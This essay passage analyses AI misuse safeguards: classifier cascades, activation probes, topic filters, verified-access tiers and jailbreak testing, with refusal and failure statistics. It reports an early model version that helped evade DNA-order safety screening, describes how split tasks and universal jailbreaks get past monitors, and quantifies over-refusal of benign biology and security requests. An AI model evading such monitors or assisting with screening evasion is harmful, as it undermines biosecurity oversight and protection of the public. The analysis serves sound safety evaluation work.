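Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. As before, a failure is serious if a single method gets answers to more than five of the eight weapons questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious failures found | Failures per million test queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
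| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe with second classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The last system uses by far the least computation and has the lowest measured failure rate, but two of the others refuse less traffic. It uses an eighth of the computation of the two-stage cascade but makes about 140 more refusals per million queries. The probe may account for some of the extra refusals, since it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The refusal figures also come from different periods and models, and they include correct refusals, so they do not isolate the effect on honest users.

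Anthropic reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate compared with the original 2025 system, whose rate was 0.38%. The first row of the table shows a later version of that design, with its own thresholds, that refused only 0.073% of traffic. The new rate is about a third lower than that version's. Much of the improvement for honest users therefore came before the probe was added, and some of it came before the exchange classifier.

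The saving in computation is easier to confirm. If the original system added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, close to the roughly 1% that Anthropic gives for the new system.

The evidence about robustness is weaker, because the last row is based on one failure in about 198,000 attempts. If the final system and the two-stage cascade were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the final system about half the time. For the same comparison with the separate classifiers, the figure is about 15%. These estimates are as rough as the earlier ones, but they support the claim that Anthropic cut costs drastically without an obvious loss of protection, which is probably the more useful finding for anyone running a large service.

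Paid testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that worked on all eight questions. They didn't find one for the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside the testing programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Testers can therefore miss a universal jailbreak that a better-equipped attacker could find.

### Filtering by topic first

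OpenAI switched on its safeguards for high biological capability when it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use a browser and run code. This was a precaution, as OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help someone cause serious biological harm. These safeguards also use two tiers of monitoring, but the first tier does a different job from Anthropic's probe.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the current version, which covers biology and chemistry as well as cybersecurity. Fast classifiers, some reading text and others reading activations, check whether the content concerns one of these subjects. If any classifier flags the content, it goes to the second tier, a language model trained to reason about OpenAI's safety policy. This model decides which threat category, if any, the response belongs to and blocks high-risk responses.

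A topic filter only has to recognise the subject of a message, not whether it is harmful. An innocent-looking question about growing a virus is still about biology, so the filter sends it to the second-tier reasoning model, whereas a first stage that looks for harmful content might not flag it. This helps when someone splits a biological task into parts that are all still about biology. However, the expensive reasoning model then has to process a lot of ordinary science. The filter also misses tasks whose parts fall outside the chosen subjects, such as the résumé and reference in the job fraud.

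Even when the first tier flags part of a split task, the second tier may let it through, because it decides about a particular response and that response may be acceptable. Whether the monitor stops the task then depends on how much of the earlier conversation it uses and whether its policy covers dual-use help. OpenAI's policy restricts some of this help, and its monitors block certain kinds of laboratory troubleshooting and, for users outside its access programmes, large-scale searches for software vulnerabilities.

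In July 2026, OpenAI added classifiers for higher-risk uses to two of the three models it released that month (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). These classifiers read the model's activations while it writes. If they detect a pattern that may lead to harmful content, the service pauses the output and runs a separate check, then either blocks the answer or resumes it. The pause stops a harmful answer at the point of the alarm and makes an honest user wait only briefly if the alarm was false, so this design avoids some of the tradeoff between speed and accuracy that streaming monitors usually face.

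A monitor that uses probes is specific to one model because activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes its classifiers separately for each. A monitor that reads text can be reused on another model, though it may still need retraining when users or policies change. An outside company that can reach a model only through its public interface cannot use probes.

Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini, described earlier, read only the input. If the ten-token version made the final decision, its 1.2% false positive rate would mean refusing about 12,000 of every million harmless long prompts. That rate would be low for a first stage that only flags prompts for further checks. It is well below the 5.5% that Anthropic's probe escalates, although the two figures come from very different traffic.

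The three companies have therefore all turned to activations for screening that takes little compute, while Anthropic and OpenAI leave the final decision to a second stage with more information. They disagree about what the first stage should look for. I expect that choice to matter more for split tasks than for jailbreaks, but no published study has compared a topic filter with a harm probe on the same split tasks.

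### The cost to biologists and security researchers

A refusal rate averaged over all traffic doesn't show which users are refused. Most people never ask about pathogens or software exploits, so a monitor for these subjects can refuse a tiny share of all queries but a large share of a virologist's.

Tests on biology questions give a better idea of that drawback. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, sent OpenAI's safeguarded models requests that it had sorted into those a model should refuse and those it should answer. OpenAI's card gives the results for two generations of models, alongside OpenAI's own test of how often the model, without the monitors, wrongly refuses benign biology questions.

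| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Requests meant for refusal that the full system refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Benign requests that the full system refused | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| Benign requests that the model alone refused | 1.1% | 2.2% |

Astra's safeguards caught more harmful requests than the older system but also refused nearly five times as many benign ones. If one biology question in 100 deserves refusal, then out of 10,000 questions the older system would refuse about 66 correctly and 99 wrongly, while Astra's would refuse about 83 correctly and 465 wrongly. That is roughly 22 extra wrong refusals for each additional harmful request stopped. This tradeoff could still be worthwhile for the most serious biological risks, but it would be a poor one for misuse with smaller consequences.

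SecureBio's benign questions may be harder than those most biologists ask, and the test counts both evasive answers and outright blocks as refusals. The results also combine the model's own refusals with those of the monitors, so they do not show which caused the extra mistakes.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI made its cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before and acknowledged that this would create friction for honest users. It let people in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model, so honest users could still get an answer, though a weaker one. This option protects less against attackers who split a task across requests, because each request may need only ordinary work, which a less capable model can often do.

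When an account is flagged repeatedly, OpenAI may monitor it more closely, apply stricter blocking, restrict certain capabilities or ban it, sometimes after a person has reviewed the case. OpenAI calls enforcement against whole accounts a "coarse tool" in a field where the same work can be defensive or criminal. Businesses that build on its models can attach an identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

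OpenAI also gives its monitors more context for accounts that it considers higher risk, and has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from those accounts. This works like a cascade applied to users. It saves computation and spares most honest users the stricter rules, but the monitor will not read more of the history of someone whose requests never look suspicious.

### Access for verified users

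Companies can use evidence from outside the conversation to tell apart a security consultant and a criminal who send identical requests. If the consultant has proved who they are and who they work for, the service can answer their request and refuse the same one from a stranger.

OpenAI runs one such programme for life-science organisations and another for security work. For the second, it planned to open Astra's most advanced abilities first to a group of testers and then to a wider set of defenders, through a form of access called Daybreak Blue. According to the system card, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that a vulnerability is real) with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For exercises in which a team attacks a system with its owner's permission, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

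These numbers measure the harm the default settings do to defenders as much as the benefit of verification. Defenders need proof-of-concept exploits to decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, but an unverified defender will almost always fail to get one. A student, a volunteer who maintains free software or a researcher in a country the programme excludes may have an honest purpose but no easy way to prove it.

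Verified users still face limits on what the model will do. On a separate test of advanced cyber requests, many of them outside the programme's purpose, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI says its access programmes still include monitoring and block the most dangerous kinds of help. It also plans for the theft of trusted accounts, among other threats, and requires individual members to turn on stronger account security. Someone who steals a verified account gains its wider permissions as well as its ordinary-looking history.

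Relaxing the monitors for some users makes safety depend more on the model's own refusals, which can change unexpectedly between versions. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test that asked agents to evade DNA manufacturers' safety screening of orders. Earlier models had refused all of these requests even with the biology classifiers turned off, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. In some cases it replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and then helped with the method, and SecureBio warns that such help could be applied to a harmful case.

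Every version with the production safeguards refused all the requests, so on this test the monitors made up for the model's own failures to refuse. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request even without the classifiers. SecureBio considers the model's own refusals an important second layer because an attacker might get past the classifiers, or OpenAI might disable them for trusted users. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI also reported a decline in resistance to jailbreaks while developing these models and responded by changing what they refuse.

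The harmless substitution also shows, on a small scale, why split tasks are hard to monitor. A monitor that checked only the material in the answer would find nothing dangerous, even though the method might be exactly what the user lacked.

### Jailbreak tests and split tasks

Anthropic's contests measure how hard it is to find one method that extracts detailed answers to a fixed list of weapons questions. OpenAI's tests of Astra have a similar emphasis. Four private organisations found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria, while the company's own automated searches found several jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, which it then worked to fix. Universal jailbreaks deserve this attention because one person can discover a method and thousands can copy it, but a user who asks only permitted questions does not need one.

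The number of failures per million test queries does not measure recall. It depends on how skilled the testers are, how much they are paid for success and how often they resubmit small variations of the same idea. If testers doubled their total number of queries by adding hopeless ones, the rate would halve without any change in the monitor. Measuring recall on decomposed tasks would require a set of such tasks, a judgement about when each one becomes dangerous, and a count of how many the monitor stopped before that point.

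The low refusal rates may not carry over to other kinds of misuse. Few honest people ask for anything like instructions for a chemical weapon, so a monitor can be strict about that subject and still refuse only 0.05% of traffic. Résumés, references and translations are among the most common requests. A monitor strict enough to catch job fraud from single exchanges would refuse a large share of everyday requests, and Anthropic's older classifiers had trouble with harmless conversations about job applications.

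To account for gradual misuse, OpenAI's threat model for Astra assumes that users can combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts and tools. OpenAI also assesses cyber risk across whole campaigns and uses automated systems to look for unsafe patterns across conversations. Astra did better than its predecessors on one group of tests, on self-harm and violence, in which usually no single message reveals the user's intention. But those tests score the model's replies, so they provide little evidence of how many such conversations a separate monitor would flag.

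OpenAI worries less about a single bad biology answer slipping past one layer of defence, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, specific help over many steps. The more suspicious each step looks, the more the extra steps help the defender. If a task takes seven requests and the monitor has an independent 30% chance of stopping each one, it has a 92% chance of stopping at least one. If each request looks like average traffic, of which the monitor refuses 0.05%, that chance falls to about 0.35%.
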